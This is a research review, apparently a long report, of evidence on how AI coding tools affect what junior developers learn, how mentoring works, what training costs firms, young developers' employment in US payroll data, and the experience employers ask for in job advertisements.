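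The effect varied widely around this average. Bachelor's students, the people most like new juniors, understood their code about equally well with AI (87 percent) and without it (88 percent). Martin-Lopez and colleagues suspect that these students' tasks involved too few design choices to ask hard questions about. Master's students' understanding fell the most with AI. AI helped enormously with writing a set of automated tests from scratch, but their understanding scores on that task averaged 55 percent with AI and 93 percent without.

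Programmers may understand their code less well when they use agents than when they use chat tools. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computing students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, and half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Agent users built a better first version in less time, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot. Agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, agent users did worse.

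Students who knew more about web programming built better first versions with the chatbot. With the agent, novices did as well as experts, although the experts still understood their code better. So an employer who sees only finished work from agent users may not be able to tell who understands it.

Balepur and colleagues did not tell students that questions would follow, and people may read code more carefully when they expect to explain it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, also hid the purpose of their experiment. They had 35 people write one short program by hand and another with an AI chat, then planted errors in both. Participants found 11 percent more errors, and worked 20 percent faster, in the code they had written by hand. Oertel and colleagues cite memory research in which relying on an aid did almost no harm when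 people knew that a test was coming. In programming, a warning does not seem to remove the problem, since Shen and Tamkin told their participants about the quiz and still found a gap.

Forgetting code is a weaker sign of harm, because working developers forget theirs too, and what matters is whether they can understand it when they come back to it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished in 16 minutes instead of 24, but only 48 percent could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, against 85 percent of those without AI. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI users could not recall any line.

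### How mentoring changes

Newcomers to open-source software often learn from mentors who review their code. Google Summer of Code, which Google has run since 2005, pays newcomers to work on such projects under volunteer mentors, and some of them later become mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read 15 discussions about AI on the programme's private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen from 132 volunteers to cover a range of experience and opinions about AI. They did not interview any newcomers, and three of the researchers work at Google.

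Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and by small starter tasks, but AI can now produce both. One mentor picked an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated reply. Mentors therefore spent more time checking work and had less time to teach. One mentor estimated that reviewing a contribution took 20 to 30 percent longer when its author declared AI use. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

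Some mentors found AI useful, such as for giving newcomers instant feedback on simple mistakes. Rules worked better when they focused on whether contributors understood their code. A mentor can rarely prove that AI wrote a piece of code but can always ask the contributor to explain it, and the contributor learns from doing so.

In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) studied paid work in South Korea. In March 2026 they interviewed six developers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet entered the workforce. They recruited everyone through their own networks. The experienced developers said they now used AI to do the small fixes and routine coding that juniors used to get. A startup founder who had let many juniors go in late 2025 saw no effect on the company's output and could not think of anything a junior did better than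 an AI subscription costing 100,000 won. The founder also wondered who would become the next senior and said nobody had a solution.

A senior at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect juniors in large firms, though a single interview can't establish that.

All eight students and graduates said they now got good results without the struggle they remembered from before AI. One got the same grade in two courses on similar subjects but learned much more in the one taken without AI. That student had wanted to work without AI but started using it because classmates who did were getting nearly perfect scores. If other students feel the same pressure, advice to use AI sparingly won't help much unless universities change how they grade.

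### Who pays for training?

The economists Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, treat junior jobs as apprenticeships, in which novices do simple work for an expert in exchange for training. If AI does the simple work, novices can no longer offer it in return.

In the earlier made-up example, an agent that could do a junior's routine work raised the cost of three years' training from $90,000 to $300,000. Cutting the junior's pay can't solve this, because even an unpaid junior would take up $20,000 of colleagues' time a year and produce only $10,000 of work.

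A trained developer can also leave. If half of them do, the firm spends $600,000 for each one it keeps, while the industry spends only $300,000 for each one trained. Suppose a trained developer is worth $400,000 more than their pay to whichever firm employs them. Training is then worthwhile for the industry but a loss for the firm that does it, so firms will wait for each other to train people. Before agents, the firm would have spent $180,000 for each developer it kept, so training would have been profitable.

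*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) applies a similar argument to the whole economy. Juniors acquire tacit knowledge by working with experienced people, but firms that automate entry-level work don't account for the knowledge later generations lose. In Ide's model, this automation raises output at first but slows growth later. AI assistants can partly make up for skills people never learned, but this gives juniors less reason to learn them.

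These are theories, and they leave room for a better outcome. Garicano and Rayo point out that AI can also make experts more productive, which makes training more valuable, and a junior with an agent may do work worth far more than $10,000. The Korean founder behaved as the theory predicts. Junior hiring has fallen too, but that may have other causes. If seniors become scarce, their pay will rise and firms will have more reason to train people again, though new seniors would take years to appear. But firms that expect agents to replace seniors as well have little reason to train anyone.

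### Skills that people can stop learning

Programmers have stopped learning skills before without much harm. Most developers today can't write the machine instructions that a processor runs, because a program called a compiler produces them from languages such as COBOL. Anthropic expects the same to happen with remembering syntax. If so, experiments that ask people to recall their code test a skill that few will need.

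The comparison with compilers is less reassuring about debugging. Developers stopped reading machine instructions because compilers almost never get them wrong, but very few developers fully trust code written by AI. As long as that is true, somebody has to notice when a program is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in debugging. If agents become as reliable as compilers, juniors who never learned to debug will have lost much less.

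AI can also help people do and learn new things. In Choudhuri's survey of 331 Microsoft developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 37 percent described doing work they had not been able to do before. Developers also said they had learned new skills with AI. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026), 73 percent of students said that AI reviews of their code had improved their understanding of good practice. Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed junior developers in Brazil, one of whom compared AI to a personal tutor, but most thought they learned less deeply with it.

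These are people's own impressions, and test results have been less encouraging. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment in which some students had a general chatbot and others had an AI tutor that gave advice without revealing the solution. Both groups scored higher on the exercises than students without AI, but neither learned more.

A larger trial in school mathematics gave a similar result. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems, but when they lost access they scored 17 percent worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely removed the harm, but did not improve exam results. These findings may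 not carry over to developers, because the exam tested what students could do alone and developers usually keep their tools at work. Developers also have more reason to understand their programs than pupils have to understand practice problems, since they find out when a program fails and may have to repair it a month later.

Supervision may help junior developers learn more than a better tool would. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a university project course in which the heaviest AI users understood very little of their code midway through. After instructors pointed this out, understanding generally improved, including in some teams that kept using AI heavily. But the course had no comparison group. At work, this kind of supervision also takes time from senior developers, who already have more code to review.

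Based on the experiments so far, people who let AI do most of the thinking on a task probably learn less from it, but it is unclear how much this matters after several years of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use the skills they have, while experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. A firm could see its juniors' output double without noticing that they were learning less. Unless somebody regularly gives new juniors the same debugging test without AI, the first clear sign of a shortage of senior developers may be a rise in their pay.

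## Are fewer junior developers being hired, and is AI the cause?

Fewer people in their early twenties work as software developers in the United States than when ChatGPT came out, mostly because firms have hired fewer of them. It is much harder to say how much of this decline AI caused, because interest rates rose, a tax rule changed and a hiring boom ended at about the same time. Any of these could have hurt young developers even without AI.

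### What the payroll records show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose US clients employ more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used its payroll records to follow a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They grouped employees by age and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

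Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81).

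Of the 21 missing workers, 11 are an actual fall in employment and 10 are growth that did not happen, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of jobs were lost. The comparison therefore assumes that, without AI, the number of young accountants and developers would have grown as fast as the number of young waiters and home health aides. The exposed occupations employed 57 percent of 22-to-25-year-olds in 2022, so gains elsewhere offset most of the losses there, and total employment in the age group fell by 2 percent.

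The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at each age, using firms with records back to 2018.

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed |
| --- | --- |
| 22–25 | 17.9 percentage points lower |
| 26–30 | 4.8 points lower |
| 31–34 | 1.4 points lower |
| 35–40 | 0.1 points higher |
| 41–49 | 3.1 points higher |
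| 50 and over | 0.9 points lower |

Only the youngest group's gap is clearly different from zero. Any explanation has to account for this age pattern, because a 45-year-old accountant works in the same industry and economy as a 23-year-old one.

The gap has also grown. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the shortfall at 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent eleven months later. It may now be widening more slowly, according to the October 2026 update of a public dashboard from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three researchers work. The dashboard uses similar ADP data, and the update gives separate figures for young men and women. Since November 2022, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 1.3 percent a year in the least exposed,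 so the gap widened by 5.8 points a year. In the past year it widened by only 1.8 points, because young women's employment fell in the least exposed occupations too. For young men, the gap widened by 5.2 points a year on average and by 4.2 points in the past year. These figures are probably noisy, because the least exposed fifth has only about 6 percent of the sample's employees.

The size of the fall depends partly on how the researchers handled missing job titles. ADP has no title for about 30 percent of workers, and the researchers filled many of these gaps with a title the same person had at another time. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent with this method and by 8 percent without it, though the age pattern appears either way.

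### Young software developers

Software developers are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. According to the dashboard, employment has fallen a lot since November 2022 for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for the next age groups, and grown for older developers. The fall for the youngest group was 20 percent, according to January 2026 slides about *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that use records up to September 2025. Employment of young workers in less exposed occupations grew about 10 percent, so employment of young developers is roughly a quarter lower than if it had kept pace (0.80/1.10 is 0.73).

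This is consistent with the official count of all developers, which hardly grew between 2023 and 2025. Firms seem to have kept their experienced developers and added few new ones. Age is only a rough guide to experience, though, because someone who gets a first developer job at 32 after a career in nursing counts as an older worker in these data.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, attribute the steep decline among young developers to "various factors", not AI alone.

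### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

An occupation can lose young workers because firms dismiss more of them or because firms hire fewer. The researchers counted a hire when someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a departure when someone dropped off it. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI. For young workers, the drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce. But the hiring rates for young workers in these two groups of occupations diverged after 2022.

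A small cut in hiring quickly reduces the number of developers aged 22 to 25, because about a quarter of them turn 26 every year. Suppose firms employ 1,000 developers in this age group, and each year 250 turn 26 and another 150 leave their jobs. The firms have to hire 400 young people a year to keep the number at 1,000. If they hire 350, they have 950 after one year, without laying anyone off. The same percentage cut in hiring hardly affects the number of developers in their forties, because firms need to replace far fewer of them.

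A general hiring slowdown could therefore produce some of the age pattern even if AI had no effect. It would also affect exposed occupations more, since many require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames young people's difficulties on this kind of "low-hire, low-fire" job market. The Stanford researchers reply that they found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that need no degree. This answers the objection well for young workers in general, but less well for developers, most of whom start after college.

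Layoffs may still play a part in some places. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* cites a study of unemployment claims in California by Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

### Does it matter how people use AI?

If AI is replacing young workers, the losses should be largest where people hand whole tasks to it. The researchers tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index's figures on the use of Claude to automate work and to complement it. They estimated how employment relates to each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant.

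Young workers' employment grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the use of AI to automate work was one standard deviation above average. The gap was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Using AI to complement workers had no clear link with young workers' employment, and was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers in their forties. Newer Claude data gave similar results. The researchers consider this pattern their best evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, because higher interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously produce it.

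The classification is less reliable for programming. When a user pastes in an error message, gets a fix, and comes back with the next error, the index counts this as automation use, although many people would say the user and the AI are working on the problem together. Programmers presumably have many such conversations, so their occupations would score high on automation use whether or not AI was taking over their jobs.

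The researchers also asked an AI model to rate how much the job behind each of ADP's 7,514 job titles relies on codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. The model's instructions gave programming as an example of codified knowledge, so the ratings are poor evidence of how much developers rely on tacit knowledge. The link between codified knowledge and slower growth for young workers is also no longer statistically clear after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have a degree.

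### The rival explanations

The researchers tested other explanations by adjusting for ways in which exposed occupations differ from the rest. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth after each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
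| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| Share of job advertisements that offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 points, which could be chance |

**Interest rates.** Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that take years to bring in money, as much software does. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Google offered this explanation soon after the first version of the study. The Stanford researchers adjusted for rates using estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes, and the gap was unchanged. AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive to rates than average, since the most sensitive ones include construction. The gap also kept widening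 long after rates had peaked.

The estimates date from before 2020, though. They mostly reflect industries that make goods, and they don't separate workers by age. They may well miss how sharply investor-funded software startups cut hiring in 2022.

**Over-hiring in the pandemic.** Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. When the researchers left out all computer occupations, the gap hardly changed, from 19.3 points to 19.0 in a slightly different sample of firms. Leaving out technology firms instead reduced it to 16.6 points.

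**Tax changes.** Until 2022, US firms could deduct software development costs from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. After that, they had to spread the deduction over several years. A firm that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would owe no tax under the old rule. If it could deduct only a fifth of its costs in the first year, it would owe tax on $800,000 it had already spent. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but they argue that a tax rule for software cannot explain a gap that remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

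These tests show that something has also hurt young people in exposed jobs outside software. Because the tests leave out developers, they do not show why developers did worse than other exposed young workers. Over-hiring and the tax change therefore remain good explanations for part of the fall in junior developer jobs.

**Offshoring and remote work.** Firms that learned to manage people at a distance may now hire an experienced developer abroad instead of a junior at home. Remote work also makes it harder for newcomers to learn from their colleagues. The researchers found that young workers also fell behind in jobs that are more exposed to AI but can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They concluded that outsourcing and remote work could not be the only causes. But developers can nearly always work remotely, so this test does not cover them either.

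Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, also found that juniors' share of hiring had fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but they attributed the fall to remote work. When the Stanford researchers repeated the calculation as closely as they could with ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a lower share of juniors, and remote work did not. Each team may be right about its own data. One difference is that Lambert and Schindler define a junior by the seniority of the role, while the Stanford team uses age. Until someone explains the disagreement, remote work remains a serious alternative explanation.

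### Where the Stanford evidence is weakest

Part of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed, because the pandemic hurt office work less. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points further behind. The researchers argue that if this were only a return to normal, the decline would have stopped once the gap was back to its old level.

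That is a fair point, but the speed of the decline barely changed. The gap grew by 13 points in the two and a half years before ChatGPT and by 17 points in the three and a half years since, or about 5 points a year in both periods. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have predicted something close to today's gap. If AI caused the later decline, it must have taken over just as the effect of the pandemic ran out, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. The researchers also cite work by Frank and colleagues, who found that conditions in AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

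The results are also weaker when the researchers compare occupations within the same firm. They do this because some firms have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, and young people in exposed jobs may be more likely to work for them. This method produced the study's original headline result, a 13 percent relative decline by July 2025. After the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, it gave a decline of about 7 percent by June 2026 for the most exposed fifth and about 11 percent for the next fifth. With the original study's stricter rules on which firms to include, the decline for the most exposed fifth is about 5 percent and could be zero.

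Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates have become more sensitive to such choices, and they now lead with the simpler 19 percent. By the simple measure, the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in a year, while by the stricter one it is now smaller than the original estimate of 13 percent. Comparing 19 percent with 13 percent therefore overstates the growth, because the two figures come from different methods. Using the stricter method, they also found in their February note that the decline became statistically clear only in 2024, and concluded that earlier losses were at least partly due to other causes.

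Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree makes the biggest difference, cutting the gap from about 18 points to 9. Which figure is better depends on why jobs that need degrees have done badly. If AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is better. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or firms want fewer graduates for other reasons, 9 is better. These explanations are hard to separate using the records. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are few pairs of occupations with similar education and very different exposure to compare.

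National surveys show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell about 2 points behind those in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the true figure could be zero. ADP's records show a gap of 13 points for the same period. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affects how it weights respondents. Without the weights, the survey's gap is about 5 points.

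Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which include the software industry, the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. The discrepancy is therefore a serious problem for claims about young workers in general, but a much smaller one for claims about developers.

The decline is steepest where people use AI most. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use of Claude. By region, it fell by about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. But the West also has much of the technology industry, so over-hiring and higher interest rates could have produced a similar regional pattern.

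The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

### Why other studies disagree

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not should test AI's effect on hiring more directly than comparing occupations. Two studies have done this, with different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) used US résumés and job advertisements. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Firms also increasingly left tasks that AI can do out of their advertisements for junior jobs.

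Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark, with young workers in exposed occupations falling behind. But changes in employment at Danish firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI tools were replacing juniors, firms that encourage their use should be hiring fewer juniors.

These findings could differ for several reasons. Employees use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it, so the two groups of firms compared in the Danish study may use AI about equally. A firm may also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them, before it has adopted much AI. In the American study, the firms that adopted AI early may have been planning to cut junior hiring anyway, for example because they were technology firms that had hired too many people in 2021. The first two problems would hide the effect of AI, while the third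 would exaggerate it.

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find little or no link between AI and job losses. Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026), at Yale's Budget Lab, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and found no relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, even after accounting for other differences between occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

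These results do not contradict the payroll records. Even if the 19 percent shortfall is real and AI caused all of it, it would come to 0.9 percent of all jobs. In the Stanford sample, workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of employees, 57 percent of them are in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and 21 workers are missing there for every 100 (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). Spread over three and a half years, the loss is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to see in a survey of all workers. The Current Population Survey also has too few people in each combination of age and occupation to measure young workers separately with any precision.

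Crane and Soto found a slowdown of about 3 percent a year among coders, a larger effect than the Yale team found, as one would expect for one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Their figure covers coders of all ages, so we can't tell from it whether the slowdown was mostly among juniors. Klein Teeselink (2025) compared British firms by how exposed their work was to AI and found that highly exposed firms cut jobs mainly in junior positions.

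| Study | Comparison | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canaries in the Coal Mine | US occupations by exposure and age, to June 2026 | Young workers in exposed occupations 19% short |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | US firms that adopted AI and firms that did not | Sharp fall in junior employment at adopters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers by age, and firms by whether they encourage AI | Same age pattern, but no difference between firms |
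| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hiring, by AI exposure and remote work | Fall in exposed jobs, explained by remote work |
| Gimbel and colleagues | US workers of all ages | No relationship with exposure |
| Crane and Soto | US coders of all ages, before and after ChatGPT | Growth about 3% a year slower |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Highly exposed US workers and others | No clear rise in unemployment, tentative signs of less hiring of the young |
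| Klein Teeselink | British firms by exposure | Cuts mainly in junior positions |

The period a study covers also matters. Johnston and Makridis (2026) used US data up to 2024 and found that employment grew more in sectors with more exposure to AI. The stricter Stanford estimates show a decline only from 2024, so a study that stops there would miss most of it, along with almost any effect of coding agents. Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, found lower early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. Some of that decline may have begun earlier, and a fall within weeks of the release would be suspiciously quick for a tool that few firms had tried.

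The studies agree most about young workers. Nearly all those that look at them separately find that they have done worse in occupations exposed to AI, whatever the country or data source. The studies disagree mainly about the cause.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

For young workers in jobs exposed to AI generally, the simple comparison gives an employment shortfall of 19 percent, and the stricter ones give 5 to 11 percent. The shortfall for young developers is roughly 27 percent. If AI has reduced their employment by 7 to 11 percent, it explains between a quarter and two fifths of that shortfall. Most of the rest would then be due to causes that hit software especially hard, such as over-hiring, interest rates and the tax change.

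That may be too low, because AI is better at coding than at most other work and has probably affected junior developers more than the average young worker in an exposed job. In Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot, the closest thing to an experiment, early adopters cut their hiring of junior software engineers by about 40 percent. In the earlier example, firms that employ 1,000 young developers and cut their yearly hiring from 400 to 240 would have 686 after three years, a fall of 31 percent. If half of all firms did this, the total number of young developers employed would fall by 16 percent, most of the 20 percent fall in ADP's records. But the study covers large firms, and other employers may have hired some of the juniors those firms turned away.

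The steady decline before ChatGPT and the Danish result both suggest a smaller role for AI. AI probably accounts for between a quarter and a half of the shortfall among young developers so far, with a larger share since 2024 than before. The evidence conflicts, so only the broad outline of this estimate deserves much confidence. There is perhaps a 90% chance that AI has reduced junior hiring at all, and a 10% chance that it explains nearly the whole shortfall.

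Payroll counts will soon be a worse guide to whether AI is reducing junior hiring. Enrolment in computer science has been falling since 2025, so fewer graduates will be seeking developer jobs by the end of the decade. The number of developers aged 22 to 25 could then keep falling even if firms wanted as many as before. Starting pay should help distinguish a shortage of graduates, which would raise it, from weak demand, which would not. In the ADP records so far, young people's starting pay shows no obvious relationship with AI exposure.

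## Which programming skills are gaining or losing value?

Payroll records show how many young developers firms employ, but not what those developers can do. Job advertisements list the experience and skills that employers want, and often the pay. They show fairly clearly that employers now want more experience, but they are much weaker evidence about particular skills.

### More experience for the same job

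In December 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research group, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code published a study of tens of millions of job advertisements. Girls Who Code teaches programming, so it has a reason to argue that computer science still pays. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures for software developers.

| | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
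| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Advertisements asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 (+26%) |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 (+20%) |

The headline 27 percent fall is in beginners' share of job advertisements. The number of beginner advertisements has dropped by nearly 30 percent since ChatGPT's release. Skillenai, a data company, finds a similar beginner share. CPA Practice Advisor's *Top Tech Entry Jobs are Data Analysts and Software Engineers* (2026) reports that 14.3 percent of the software engineer advertisements the company collected this spring were for entry-level or junior candidates.

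Most of the shift came too early for AI to explain it. In early 2022 the beginners' share was 8.6 points above the share for people with ten years' experience. By early 2023 that lead was gone, and by early 2026 beginners were 1.8 points behind. At least four fifths of the change (8.6 of 10.4 points) therefore took place within about a year, and at the end of that year ChatGPT was only a few months old and few firms could have reorganised around it. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the study, told Lichtenberg that over-hiring can't explain a decline of this size that also reached paralegals and marketing assistants. Rao may be right about the years since 2023, but the end of the hiring boom probably caused most of the early decline.

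The pay gap has also widened less than the senior figure suggests. Senior advertisements offered 44 percent more than entry-level ones in 2022 and 52 percent more in 2026. Entry-level pay peaked at around $118,000 in late 2025 and has slipped since. Some of the rise at both levels may come from a change in which employers publish pay, because California and Washington began requiring it in January 2023.

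Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that, in the first year after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements asking for three years' experience or less fell by about 14 percent relative to those asking for more. The relative fall for juniors was 11 to 13 percent larger in software development than in other computing occupations, and mechanical engineering had no such break. The fall began almost immediately, which again seems quick for a tool so new to firms.

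Job advertisements for developers required an average of 5.30 years' experience in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 years a year later. Nearly all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles, rather than from a shift towards senior titles. A graduate who searches for "software engineer" jobs therefore finds that employers want more experience than before.

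### Which skills do advertisements name?

Westby and colleagues also asked which skills became more common in junior advertisements. For each skill, they calculated what share of the advertisements naming it were for juniors, and compared that share in November 2023 with the previous year's trend.

| Skill named | Junior share, Nov 2023 | Junior share if the trend had continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
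| Interpersonal communication | 20.9% | 0% |
| Problem solving | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| Programming languages | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Attention to detail | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| Artificial intelligence | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Machine learning | 16.8% | 33.5% |

The paper concludes that employers now want juniors with skills that complement AI, but its table is weak support for that. Communication ranks first only because a straight line through one year of falling figures reached zero, which is an unrealistic forecast. Problem solving and attention to detail gained two to four points, about the same as programming languages, the skill that AI is supposed to be replacing.

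There is better evidence that AI skills did not protect juniors. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior developer advertisements that named a skill in AI or machine learning fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46 percent. (The paper gives 86.1 percent, which is the drop divided by the later count.) Senior advertisements that named such a skill fell by only 9 percent. The skills were mostly for building AI systems, such as PyTorch, a library for training models, so the figures don't show whether skill with a coding agent helps a junior get hired.

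### A partial recovery in 2025 and 2026

US job advertisements for software developers rose by almost 15 percent between February 2025 and mid-2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. Developer advertisements were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent, with some jobs counted in both groups. The recovery began around the launch of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so such agents may be creating work for experienced developers. A rebound from a deep slump might produce a similar pattern.

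The recovery in engineering openings may already have stopped. Openings grew by 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and only 2.5 percent in the past year, according to data on more than 9,000 technology companies in *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026). There were fewer openings in November than in March.

### An advertisement is not a hire

Rachitsky also reports that hires of engineers have fallen by 17 percent since January 2024, while openings have risen by 44 percent. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky, who runs a job board, thinks good engineers have become harder to find. But the figures cover openings worldwide and hires only in the US, so firms may be hiring outside the US instead.

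The number of advertised openings can also rise without any extra jobs. A firm that wants one developer may advertise in four cities, or leave an advertisement up in case somebody exceptional applies. A language model can now write the text and a list of desirable skills in seconds, so adding another advertisement or skill takes almost no effort. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) corrects for longer lists by measuring each kind of skill as a percentage of all the skills in the advertisement, but a fashionable phrase still counts as much as a real requirement.

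Hiring data support the shift away from beginners. Northeastern University's *Big tech quietly stopped hiring junior coders and the data proves it* gives figures from the investment firm SignalFire for twelve large technology companies. Their hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff is about 65 percent below its 2019 level, while their hiring of engineers is down only 11 percent. Job advertisements and hiring data both indicate that experience is gaining value, but they point to different conclusions about whether demand for developers has recovered.

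### How fast did skills turn over before language models?

Technical jobs were changing quickly long before ChatGPT. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared the skills named in 22.7 million US job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. A skill counted as new if it was common in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or become at least 20 times more frequent since then. A skill counted as obsolete if it was common in 2007 and by 2019 had disappeared or fallen to a fifth of its earlier frequency or less.

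In computer and mathematical jobs, 47 percent of the 2019 advertisements asked for at least one new skill, compared with 29 percent across all occupations. Only about 16 percent of the 2007 computing advertisements named a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Python and R were among the fastest-growing software skills, while Adobe Flash and the Solaris operating system were among those that became obsolete. Technical jobs that required twelve years' experience were as likely to ask for a new skill as entry-level ones, so senior people had to keep up as well.

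*Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) reports that web frameworks, cloud computing and AI took a growing share of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow between 2009 and 2022, while advanced programming concepts, such as safely running several parts of a program at once, took a shrinking share. This is some evidence against advising students to learn the fundamentals, but the share may have shrunk only because the site already had good answers.

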